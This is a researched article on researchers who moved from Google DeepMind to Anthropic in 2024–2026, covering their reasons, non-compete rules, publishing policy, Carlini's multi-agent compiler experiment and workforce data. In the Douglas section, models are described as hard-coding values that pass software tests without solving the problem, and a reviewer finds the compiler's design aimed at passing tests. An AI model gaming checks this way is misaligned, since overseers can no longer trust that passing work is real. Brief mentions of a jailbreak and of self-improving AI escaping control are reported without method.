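# Researchers who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, 2024–2026

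## Who moved, and when

Between October 2024 and November 2026, at least eleven researchers and research managers left Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini AI models, for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The best known is John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging Google Brain, its in-house AI research group founded in 2011, with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. The merger complicates career histories because people who had joined Brain became Google DeepMind employees without changing jobs. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini joined Brain in 2018, after his PhD, and left Google DeepMind in 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) counts the whole period as one stretch of seven years.

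Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Researchers who move there from Google DeepMind join a competitor in which Google has a financial interest. Google committed in 2023 to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic.

### The change of leadership at Google DeepMind

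Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was chief executive of the merged laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery business of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* that Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, announced at the same time that he was leaving after 27 years at Google. Dean and three senior colleagues were starting their own company, Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor.

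Accounts differ on how much this changed. Hassabis told staff that he was handing over day-to-day duties to make time for the big picture. The Information played down the news, saying that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day and that Hassabis was its public face. An engineer at the company similarly told Fortune (2026) that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. Another engineer said that many colleagues were upset about losing Hassabis and some of DeepMind's separation from Alphabet. Staff in London had also worried for months that power was shifting to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, though a Google spokesperson disputed that any such shift was happening.

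Ten of the eleven moves to Anthropic became public before the handover, so it cannot have prompted them. If the two are connected, the moves may have helped prompt the handover, since Axios described the reshuffle as following employee pushback and several prominent exits.

### Whose moves count

The list includes researchers and research managers whose last employer before Anthropic was Google DeepMind. Identifying the last employer takes some care because press coverage tends to name a person's most famous employer, which is often an earlier one.

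The clearest case is Durk Kingma, who announced on 1 October 2024 that he was joining Anthropic. Headlines correctly called him an OpenAI co-founder, but Quinn, in *Another OpenAI Co-founder Joins Anthropic Amid Exec Exodus*, described him as leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, when he had left OpenAI six years earlier. According to the news site Maginative, Kingma helped found OpenAI in 2015 and led its algorithms team, then went to Google Brain in 2018, where he led projects on generative models for text, images and video. He is included here because he became a Google DeepMind researcher when Google Brain merged with DeepMind.

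The mistake is understandable. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, had gone to Anthropic that summer, and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had just resigned, so Kingma's post looked like news of another departure from OpenAI. Digital Watch's *Former OpenAI leader Durk Kingma joins Anthropic* also wrongly credits him with a crucial part in developing ChatGPT at OpenAI. The same article says he left in 2018, and ChatGPT came out in 2022.

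Niki Parmar does not count because she did not come to Anthropic directly from Google DeepMind. She co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. She left Google before the merger and co-founded two startups, Adept and Essential AI, before joining Anthropic. Nolan's 2025 article correctly names both her and Neil Houlsby as ex-Google researchers who had gone to Anthropic, but only Houlsby went there from Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who once worked at DeepMind, does not count either, because he came to Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024.

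This section also excludes researchers who left for other companies, however prominent. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, within days of Jumper. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* covers both departures as one story.

### The moves

| Name | Date of announcement | Position left at Google DeepMind | Role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
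| Durk Kingma | 1 October 2024 | Researcher on generative models | Not specified in his announcement |
| Julian Schrittwieser | 28 October 2024 | Researcher on game-playing AI (AlphaZero, MuZero) | Member of technical staff |
| Behnam Neyshabur | Late 2024 | Researcher | Member of technical staff |
| Harsh Mehta | Late 2024 | Researcher | Member of technical staff |
| Neil Houlsby | 13 February 2025 | Researcher in Zurich | Research at the Zurich office |
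| Sholto Douglas | Early 2025 | Researcher on Gemini | Member of technical staff, reinforcement learning |
| Nicholas Carlini | 5 March 2025 | Researcher on security and privacy | Safety and security research, at first for one year |
| John Jumper | 19 June 2026 | Vice president; co-creator of AlphaFold | Not stated |
| Jonas Adler | 24 June 2026 (press report) | Researcher on AI coding | Not stated |
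| Alexander Pritzel | 24 June 2026 (press report) | Researcher on pretraining | Not stated |
| Jasjeet Sekhon | 16 November 2026 | Chief strategy officer | Work on Claude's "epistemic rigour" |

"Member of technical staff" is Anthropic's general title for researchers and engineers, and it does not indicate seniority. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text.

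Three people left Google DeepMind in June 2026. About two months later, Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, named Anthropic as their destination but gave no role for any of them.

The last row is a borderline case, because a chief strategy officer is not a researcher and whether the post counts as research management is a matter of judgement. The table includes him because of his work before and after he held that post. According to Jiemian News' *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官加入Anthropic* (2026), he had been chief scientist and head of AI at the investment firm Bridgewater, and before that a professor at Yale, and he announced that his work at Anthropic is on the Claude models themselves. Under a stricter reading that excludes him, the count is ten.

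Some of these dates are more reliable than others. Carlini's is the date on his own post. Jumper's comes from news reports that differ by a day. Singh's Reuters report, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, dates his post to Friday 19 June, while The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* dates it to Thursday. Time zones may explain the difference, since Thursday evening in California is already Friday in London.

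For Adler and Pritzel, 24 June is the date Bloomberg reported their plans. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, according to *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* (McCann, 2026). By 10 August, Fortune had confirmed that both had left Google to join Anthropic.

The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) called Adler and Pritzel the second pair to leave for Anthropic within a week, but the first pair was apparently Jumper and Shazeer, and only Jumper was going to Anthropic.

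Seven of the eleven moves took place in the roughly five months from October 2024 to March 2025. The table shows none for the next fifteen months, then three in under a week. People evidently kept moving during the gap. Nolan's 2026 article cites an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that a quarter of the people who had left DeepMind over the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, and most of those twelve months fall inside the gap. Most researchers change jobs without news coverage, and the table lists only those who wrote about their own moves or were prominent enough for reporters to notice.

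### Why the dates can lie months apart

The date of an announcement doesn't establish when someone left Google DeepMind or started at Anthropic. Jumper said in his announcement that he would take some time to recharge before starting. The chief strategy officer posted after he had started working at Anthropic. Carlini wrote about his new job in the future tense, after spending several months choosing between it and two other paths.

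Non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a rival for a set time, can make the interval much longer. Nolan's 2025 article reports that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses of six to twelve months against some of its AI researchers, and paying their normal salaries while they did no work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, from April 2025, adds that the clauses applied especially to people on key projects such as Gemini, and that some senior researchers faced the full year. The wait is meant to make a researcher's knowledge of the next model out of date by the time a competitor can use it. It also sets the researcher back, and one former DeepMind employee told Business Insider, "That's forever in AI."

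TechRepublic calls the year "garden leave", which in British employment practice differs slightly from a non-compete. Someone on garden leave has resigned but remains an employee on full pay until the notice period ends, while a non-compete takes effect after employment ends. A researcher on garden leave may therefore still be a Google DeepMind employee on paper many months after they stop working, and a career profile could give either the last day of work or the end of the notice period as the departure date.

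Whether a non-compete clause binds a researcher depends largely on where they work. California, where both Google and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats almost all employee non-competes as void. English courts will enforce one if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate business interests. The clauses therefore matter most for staff in London, where Fortune places Jumper, Adler and Pritzel. A six-month clause running from late June 2026 would hold a researcher back until late December, and a twelve-month clause until June 2027. Nolan's 2026 article does not mention whether any of the three had such a clause, or whether Google agreed to shorten it. Their start dates have not been reported, so their rows in the table record only a decision to join Anthropic.

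Public argument over the clauses began in March 2025, when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff kept coming to him in despair to ask how they could escape their notice periods and non-competes. He advised people not to sign such contracts. In response, Google told Business Insider that its employment contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests, given the sensitivity of the work. Google did not say how many researchers the clauses bound, but its statement is consistent with reports that they bound some and not others.

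## Four researchers' own accounts of the move

Nicholas Carlini has explained his move at greater length than the other three. He works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how AI models fail under deliberate attack, so much of his research involves showing that a system has a flaw. His public explanation is a shortened version of a document he sent to his colleagues at Google DeepMind. Sholto Douglas, Julian Schrittwieser and Durk Kingma said much less about why they moved, although Douglas and Schrittwieser have talked a lot about where they think AI is heading.

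### Carlini's complaint about publication

Carlini wrote that he no longer believed DeepMind's leadership supported the kind of security and privacy research he liked to do, though he called his colleagues and day-to-day managers fantastic. He acknowledged that he had been publishing plenty of papers, but said he had managed it only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say".

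He based the complaint on two beliefs. He believed that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. He also believed that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without the gloss of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. The second belief suggests that he objected to changes in what papers said as well as to delays, though he gave no example. He wrote that the leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting a paper approved had become considerably harder since he joined Google.

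He had given his colleagues the details and suggested improvements to the process, but he saw no compelling public interest in publishing the details. His post therefore doesn't name a blocked paper or give the length of a delay, so readers can't check the complaint from the post alone.

Four weeks later the Financial Times published a report that supports much of it. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan writes that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing.

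According to the report, three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that the company also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Both restrictions are directly relevant to Carlini's field, because a researcher who attacks large models will mostly find flaws in either Gemini or a rival's model.

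DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. ITdaily reported that DeepMind acknowledged the change in policy. A person close to the company disputed one point, telling the Financial Times that DeepMind does not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them once the affected companies have had a chance to fix the flaws. Carlini's publication record is consistent with both that statement and his own account, since he says he published those papers by ignoring the rules.

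### Why he chose Anthropic

The two alternatives Carlini weighed were a new security nonprofit and a university post. The nonprofit was a serious option, with several potential funders and much of the logistics worked out, while he considered the university only briefly. He gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic:

- He could influence the design of the most advanced models before their release. This mattered most to him.
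- He thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on theirs.
- He could leave after two months without harming anyone else, whereas a nonprofit or a university would need two or three years of commitment.

These reasons would apply equally to any company that trains large models, including OpenAI. Anthropic stood out to him for its attitude to publishing. After more than twenty hours of talking to its staff, from the co-founders to junior researchers, he concluded that they shared his view. As he understood it, Anthropic keeps its methods for training better models and building products private, but publishes safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage.

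He committed to only one year, because he thought the field was changing too fast to plan further ahead. He admitted that he had received special assurances about his freedom to do this work, and didn't know whether another recruit could get them. He also wrote that nobody should ever trust a company completely.

Carlini stayed longer than the year. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) still described him as working at Anthropic in April 2026, and on 15 June noted an Axios report that Carlini was due to meet officials at the US Commerce Department that day. Two colleagues were due to go with him, including Dave Orr, who heads Anthropic's safeguards work and was previously a director of engineering at Google DeepMind.

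The trip concerned Carlini's specialty. The US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had responded by switching them off for everyone. According to the Sherwood News page for *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, officials had given the company evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way to make a model do things its developer has blocked. Carlini co-wrote a well-known 2023 paper on such attacks.

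### The compiler experiment

Carlini's best-known project at Anthropic tests what a group of AI agents can build without supervision. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had to write it from scratch, without internet access, and it had to be able to compile the Linux operating system.

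Each agent worked in its own isolated environment on a copy of the shared code. To claim a task, it wrote a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, a loop started a new session. No agent was in charge. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents working alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests reward it.

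This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. It stopped working on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is a single huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini's solution was to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler, GCC, and only the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files from Claude's compiler, and further rounds could narrow down which ones. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

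The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working version of Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most standard test suites. However, the compiler relies on GCC for one part of booting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with all optimisations on, it produces slower code than GCC does with all of them off. By the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

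Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code. In the passages Willison quotes, he compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and called that remarkable, but thought several design choices aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem. Carlini also had mixed feelings. He used to break into companies' products for a living to test their security, and he worried that programmers might release software they had never checked.

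### Has Anthropic been as open as he expected?

Carlini has kept publishing. He released the compiler's source code along with a list of its faults. In November 2025 he published an essay, *Are large language models worth it?*, warning that malicious software could use a language model to search a victim's files for blackmail material.

The compiler is a weak test of Anthropic's openness, though, because the article presented an impressive result from Opus 4.6 on the day Anthropic released the model. Findings that are awkward or dangerous to publish are a better test, and Anthropic has held some of those back. In spring 2026 it limited an earlier version of Claude Mythos to selected partners because the model was so good at finding security flaws, a decision Willison thought necessary. In a joint statement on cryptography on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access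 to weaknesses their models had found.

Neither decision clearly breaks the understanding Carlini described. He expected Anthropic to publish research on making AI models safe. These cases involve a powerful model and flaws in other people's systems, and security researchers commonly wait for a fix before publishing details of such flaws. His expectation seems to have held for his own work. It is much harder to judge whether it has held across the company, because outsiders can't see the papers a company decides not to publish, and his years at DeepMind also looked productive from outside.

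### Sholto Douglas and reinforcement learning

Douglas studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted and took a job at the consultancy McKinsey, while doing his own AI research from ten at night until two in the morning. He came to Google after James Bradbury, an engineer there, noticed the questions he was asking online and got in touch. In March 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, with another researcher's remark that he was one of the most important people behind Gemini's success.

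While working on Gemini, he advised the pretraining researchers on what would run well on Google's hardware, and told chip designers which kinds of algorithms their chips might need to run in three years. He also worked on inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. In that interview, he spoke affectionately of Google and said world experts there would sit down and teach him whatever they knew.

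He moved to Anthropic about a year later, and his reason is unclear. Bradbury had already gone there, and so had his friend Trenton Bricken, the other guest on the podcast, but saying that they influenced him would be a guess. In an October 2025 interview on The MAD Podcast, *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth*, he said Anthropic concentrates on coding because it is the fastest path both to economic impact and to AI that helps with AI research. That explains the company's strategy and perhaps some of its appeal to him. The consultancy Global Advisors writes that Anthropic's focus on near-term economic impact and its alignment work attracted him, but it doesn't quote him saying so.

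He has been much clearer about his work, which is scaling up reinforcement learning. In May 2025 Patel asked him why AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model and only about a million on reinforcement learning. Douglas compared the timing of that spending to the launch of a long space mission, where a crew that waits for better technology can overtake one that left earlier. He said a company should make sure it has the right algorithm before paying for a large training run. Reinforcement learning also suits a gradual approach, because developers can keep adding abilities to an existing model, whereas a mistake halfway through pretraining can spoil the whole run. He expected the gap to close soon. OpenAI had already used ten times as much computing power for its o3 model as for its predecessor, o1, and everyone else was scaling up too.

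Patel objected that reinforcement learning might only make good answers more likely, without teaching the model anything new. Researchers at Tsinghua University had found that a base model, given enough attempts, could solve the same problems as a model trained with reinforcement learning. Douglas replied that the study had probably used very little computing power for the reinforcement learning. He pointed to DeepMind's Go and chess programs, which had learned to play better than any human from whether they won or lost.

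Unlike most work, those games always have a clear winner. Douglas accepted this difference and used it to explain why AI had improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Even those checks can fail, and he described models that found out which values would pass a software test and wrote them in without solving the problem.

Douglas also predicted in May 2025 that within a year AI agents would do nearly a day's worth of a junior software engineer's work. The compiler project comfortably met that standard nine months later. By then, Douglas had gone from writing about 10% of his own lines of code with Opus 4.5 to writing none with Opus 4.6, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

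In October 2025 he made a broader forecast that AI might match humans at most computer tasks within two to three years, or between October 2027 and October 2028. As of December 2026, the programming part looks well on track, since the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Other office work is harder to assess. In February 2026 Douglas called Claude quite capable with Excel but not perfect, and he still had to switch between several copies to guide them. He also conceded that few office workers spend six hours on a single task, so a model that can work that long on one can't necessarily do their jobs well.

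### Julian Schrittwieser and Durk Kingma

Schrittwieser left DeepMind after ten years, in which he worked on projects from AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to Gemini. He said he moved because he liked Claude as a product and wanted to work on it. Unlike Carlini, he did not publish a complaint.

He is better known for an essay published in September 2025. *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* compares attitudes to AI with the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when many people looked at the low number of cases and missed how fast it was doubling. He argued that people who see a chatbot make a silly mistake similarly conclude that progress has stopped. As evidence of progress, he cited the research organisation METR's finding that the length of software task a model can complete half the time was doubling roughly every seven months. He also cited OpenAI's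 GDPval test, in which the best models were already close to experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations.

He extended those trends to make two forecasts for 2026. The first was that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of the year. In February, Douglas was already describing models as semi-reliable on METR's six-to-eight-hour tasks, so this forecast came true roughly on time if it allows for models that often fail.

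The second forecast was that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of the year. This happened early on GDPval, where OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 model had equalled or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. But each task in the test is fully specified and requires one finished piece of work, while people in real jobs often have to work out what the task is. Schrittwieser and Douglas both work for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress, which is a reason to check their predictions carefully. So far, the predictions whose dates have passed have mostly held up.

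Kingma's statement is the shortest of the four. He wrote that Anthropic's approach to developing AI resonated with his own beliefs, and that he was looking forward to joining former colleagues from OpenAI and Google. He said he would work mostly from the Netherlands and visit the San Francisco area regularly. Kingma co-invented Adam, a very widely used method for adjusting a neural network during training. He didn't say what he would work on at Anthropic, or whether the approach he meant was its safety policies, its research or the way the company is run.

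Neither Kingma nor Carlini mentioned pay, so readers can't tell whether it mattered to them. Carlini said he was leaving out the details of his complaint. Someone else with a similar complaint could easily have left it out altogether, especially in a short public post that old colleagues and a new employer would read.

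## Moves known from company announcements and press reports

Neil Houlsby, John Jumper, Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta explained their moves far less than Carlini did. Public information about them comes mostly from company statements and press reports, some of which relied on unnamed sources. These are good evidence that someone moved, roughly when, and often what job they held, but poor evidence of why, and many of the reasons given in the coverage are the writer's guess.

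### Neil Houlsby and the Zurich office

Anthropic announced on 13 February 2025 that Houlsby would lead its new office in Zurich, its third in Europe after London and Dublin. He had been a senior staff research scientist and manager at Google DeepMind, according to the announcement, which is on the website of Greater Zurich Area, the region's business-promotion agency. The Zurich staff were to work on large language models and the infrastructure for training them, with a focus on multimodal abilities, which let a model handle images, sound or video as well as text.

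In *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*, Davies credits him with ten years at Google DeepMind, which must include his time at Google before the merger.

Two of his papers show why he suited the job. He was the first author of *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), which introduced adapters. At the time, developers who wanted to specialise a language model for a new task usually adjusted all of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so nine tasks required nine full copies of the model.

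Houlsby and his co-authors kept the original model fixed and inserted small extra layers, called adapters, at two points in each of its blocks. An adapter compresses the signal passing through the block into far fewer numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original signal. An untrained adapter barely changes the signal, so the model initially works as it did without adapters. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, this method scored within 0.4 percentage points of adjusting the whole model, and the parameters it added for each task equalled only 3.6% of the original model's. Storing the original model with adapters for nine tasks took 1.3 times the space of the original model alone, instead of nine times.

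Houlsby also co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the Vision Transformer. The original Transformer was designed for text, which it processes as a sequence of words or parts of words. The Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares, typically 16 pixels on each side, converts each into a list of numbers and processes the squares as if they were words. It had to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels belong together, an assumption built into earlier image models, so it did worse than those models with small training sets but matched or outperformed them with very large ones.

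The design is useful for multimodal work because a language model can process a picture in this form alongside text. Houlsby later worked on Google's PaLI models, which combine a Vision Transformer with a language model. His experience closely matches the work Anthropic said the office would do, although Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether Claude uses any of these methods.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had recruited three of his Vision Transformer co-authors from Google DeepMind for its own Zurich office, The Decoder reported (*OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*).

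Houlsby's public comments are about the new job and the city. In an interview for Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*, he called building the team "a hugely exciting challenge" and praised the local researchers and the cycling around the lake. He had lived in the area for more than ten years. These are reasons to want a job in Zurich, but they don't explain why he changed employers, since he already worked there.

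Later in 2025 Anthropic described its Zurich office as a "small research-focused office" and said that more than 100 new European jobs would go mainly to Dublin and London. By May 2026 Zurich was one of six European offices. Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) put the London staff at about 200 but gave no figure for Zurich.

In June 2026 the job site DataCareer (2026) listed a Zurich vacancy on Anthropic's Applied AI team, which helps customers use Claude, so the office may no longer do only research. The office's output is harder to judge than its size, because its work on Claude's multimodal abilities goes into company-wide model releases and outsiders can't tell which improvements came from Zurich.

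### What Jumper announced

In a short, friendly post on 19 June 2026, Jumper thanked Demis Hassabis for taking "a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his PhD. The news digest *AlphaFold team lead departs Google DeepMind after 9 years to join Anthropic* also quotes him thanking the whole laboratory for teaching him "so much about how to do great science". He called Google DeepMind a special place and said he would still be excited to hear about its discoveries.

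Jumper didn't say why he was leaving or what he would do at Anthropic. The warmth of his post is weak evidence of his reasons, since Carlini praised his colleagues in the same post in which he criticised their leaders. Google's spokesperson thanked Jumper and wished him well. Anthropic did not immediately answer a question from Reuters about his role.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Singh that OpenAI and Anthropic could promise researchers less bureaucracy and a more focused effort to build superintelligence. Luria was offering a theory about the whole job market and did not claim to know what Jumper thought.

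The Next Web blamed Jumper's exit "alone" for a roughly 6% fall in Alphabet's share price, a loss of more than $245 billion in market value. It gave no evidence for separating the effect of his departure from that of other news, such as Noam Shazeer's announcement days earlier that he was also leaving.

It is also unclear whether Jumper has started work at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that he had "recently exited" Google by 10 August. If so, he did not stay in his job until the end of the year, although a long notice period could keep him on Google's payroll until then.

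### Biology or coding?

Writers have mostly linked Jumper's move either to Anthropic's growing interest in biology or to Google's trouble with AI coding tools, which he had recently been helping to build. In *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 听雨 (2026) suggests that the coding trouble pushed him away from Google and the biology drew him to Anthropic, but notes that the real reason is unknown.

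Anthropic had been spending on biology. It launched a life sciences version of its product in October 2025. In April 2026 it paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a biotech startup with fewer than ten employees, according to The Next Web. Most of them had done computational biology at the drug company Genentech, and they brought expertise in protein design, which is close to Jumper's field.

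In June Anthropic launched Claude Science, a set of tools for automating research tasks in biology and chemistry (Coulter, 2026, *Anthropic recruits Monzo cofounder Tom Blomfield for AI compute team*). Anthropic is also working with the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, on AI agents that can classify brain cells by their shape, function and other properties.

Anthropic began this expansion before Jumper announced his move, and none of these projects depends on him. He would still be an obvious hire for this work, since he spent three years simulating proteins at D. E. Shaw Research in New York before his PhD on protein folding.

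The coding explanation for Jumper's move is based on his last job at Google, where he was a key member of the team developing AI coding, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Outlook Business. Bloomberg also reported that former employees said Google had struggled to sell coding tools to businesses. Employees and executives at DeepMind had worried in recent months that the company had no clear product for those customers. Jumper's change of subject was not unusual. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that many of his former teammates had left the project more than a year earlier.

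Bloomberg's sources described worries among staff in general, and the accounts of its report do not attribute those worries to him. Someone in his position could well have been frustrated and wanted to join a company whose coding tools were selling.

Anthropic seems more likely to want him for biology than for coding. It was already ahead of Google in coding and had plenty of people who could work on it, whereas very few people anywhere have his record in computational biology. But this is little evidence of what he wanted from Anthropic. He may have missed science after working on coding, or he may have enjoyed coding and wanted to do it somewhere more successful. The two jobs could also overlap, since much of computational biology is writing and running code.

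### Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel

News of Adler's and Pritzel's moves came out five days after Jumper's post. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said colleagues regarded both men as key contributors to Gemini. Adler had worked on AI coding and Pritzel on pretraining. Neither move had been formally announced at that point, and Google and Anthropic did not comment.

An employer can make a counter-offer, so someone whose plan to leave was reported accurately may still stay. Nolan reported on 10 August that Google was using large retention and equity bonuses to keep some staff. Nolan also confirmed that both men left, but not what they do at Anthropic.

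Nolan's later article of 27 August says they "followed" Jumper, which is true of the order of events. All three had worked on AlphaFold in London, so they may well have discussed the move or wanted to keep working together. They may equally have negotiated separately with Anthropic, which was recruiting heavily from Google DeepMind. The coverage doesn't report any conversation between them that would show whether they coordinated.

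Their past work also leaves it unclear whether they will work on biology at Anthropic. All three worked on AlphaFold and joined within weeks of each other, so it looks like Anthropic is starting a biology team. But Adler and Pritzel had most recently worked on Gemini, and Anthropic could have them do the same work on Claude.

Access to computing power is another possible motive. The Next Web reported that Google researchers had to queue for the company's AI chips because outside customers were using so much of the supply. Anthropic was one of those customers, so researchers could also get access to the chips by moving there. This explanation would fit Pritzel particularly well, because pretraining a large model takes a lot of computing power, but The Next Web was describing researchers in general and didn't quote him.

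Money's influence is just as hard to assess from outside. Axios listed it among the things researchers weigh, along with computing power, a company's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had an advantage because they were preparing to go public, so new staff could hope for a large gain.

How much someone could hope to gain from Anthropic shares depended heavily on when they joined. Davies put the company's value at around $60 billion when Houlsby's appointment became public. By May 2026 it was $965 billion, according to Coulter, about sixteen times as much. Anyone who received shares in early 2025 has probably done extremely well, but could not have counted on that when they accepted the job. Adler, Pritzel and Jumper chose Anthropic after most of that rise, when the shares had much less room to grow.

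### Neyshabur and Mehta, who stayed about a year

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025 to start a company, Mirendil. A list of researchers who joined Anthropic may therefore include people who no longer work there. Carlini had promised Anthropic only a year but stayed longer.

The table of moves lists both Neyshabur and Mehta as members of technical staff, a title that reveals little about their work. Neyshabur had co-led reasoning research for Gemini, and at Anthropic he led a team working on scientific reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) reported that Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research, at times working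 alone.

The table leaves out Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, because his job titles don't show when he left Google DeepMind or whether he went directly to Anthropic.

Mirendil, which did not yet have a product, announced on 24 June 2026 that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins led the round, and the chip company Nvidia took part. Earlier in the year, the founders had reportedly discussed raising $175 million at the same valuation.

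The company wants to build AI that does the work of an AI researcher. Its system would design experiments, search for the best training settings, evaluate the models and run the next round of training. Customers would use it to make models for their own fields. A university biology lab, for example, could build a model for finding drug targets without employing a machine-learning team. Neyshabur calls this "AI for AI for science", and has suggested that a customer might make a model to predict a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease.

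Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026, but its terms of service forbid customers from using its tools to build competing services. The company told the Wall Street Journal that this restriction was standard practice and helped keep advanced AI away from foreign adversaries. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz, which had just invested in an independent company selling such tools, argued that an independent company has to sell them because the large laboratories have a rational interest in keeping them to themselves.

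The founders also disagree with Anthropic about the risk of AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic has warned that such a system could escape human control if no one oversees it. Neyshabur and Mehta think people can supervise self-improvement, and they call it the "shortest path" to faster science.

Mehta had been building tools for automated research inside Anthropic, so this disagreement may not be why they left. Unlike Anthropic, Mirendil offers them the chance to sell such tools to customers outside Anthropic, along with a large stake in the company. Its staff of about 20 already includes other people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

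## What workforce data and staff interviews show

The eleven people in the table of moves are a small share of those who have moved between the two companies. The fullest count comes from Zeki Data, a British company also known as Zeki Research, which supplies governments, companies and foundations with data on where talented people work and move. It shared its latest analysis exclusively with Fortune, where Nolan reported the results on 27 August 2026.

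Zeki used public information compiled that month to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. It left out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a customer-facing or non-technical job, so it probably didn't count Jumper, who was a vice president. The true totals may be higher, because some people in these roles have little public information about them.

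### Where people went, and how many

Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the preceding twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, the most common destination. Another 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, while the remaining 40% chose none of the three.

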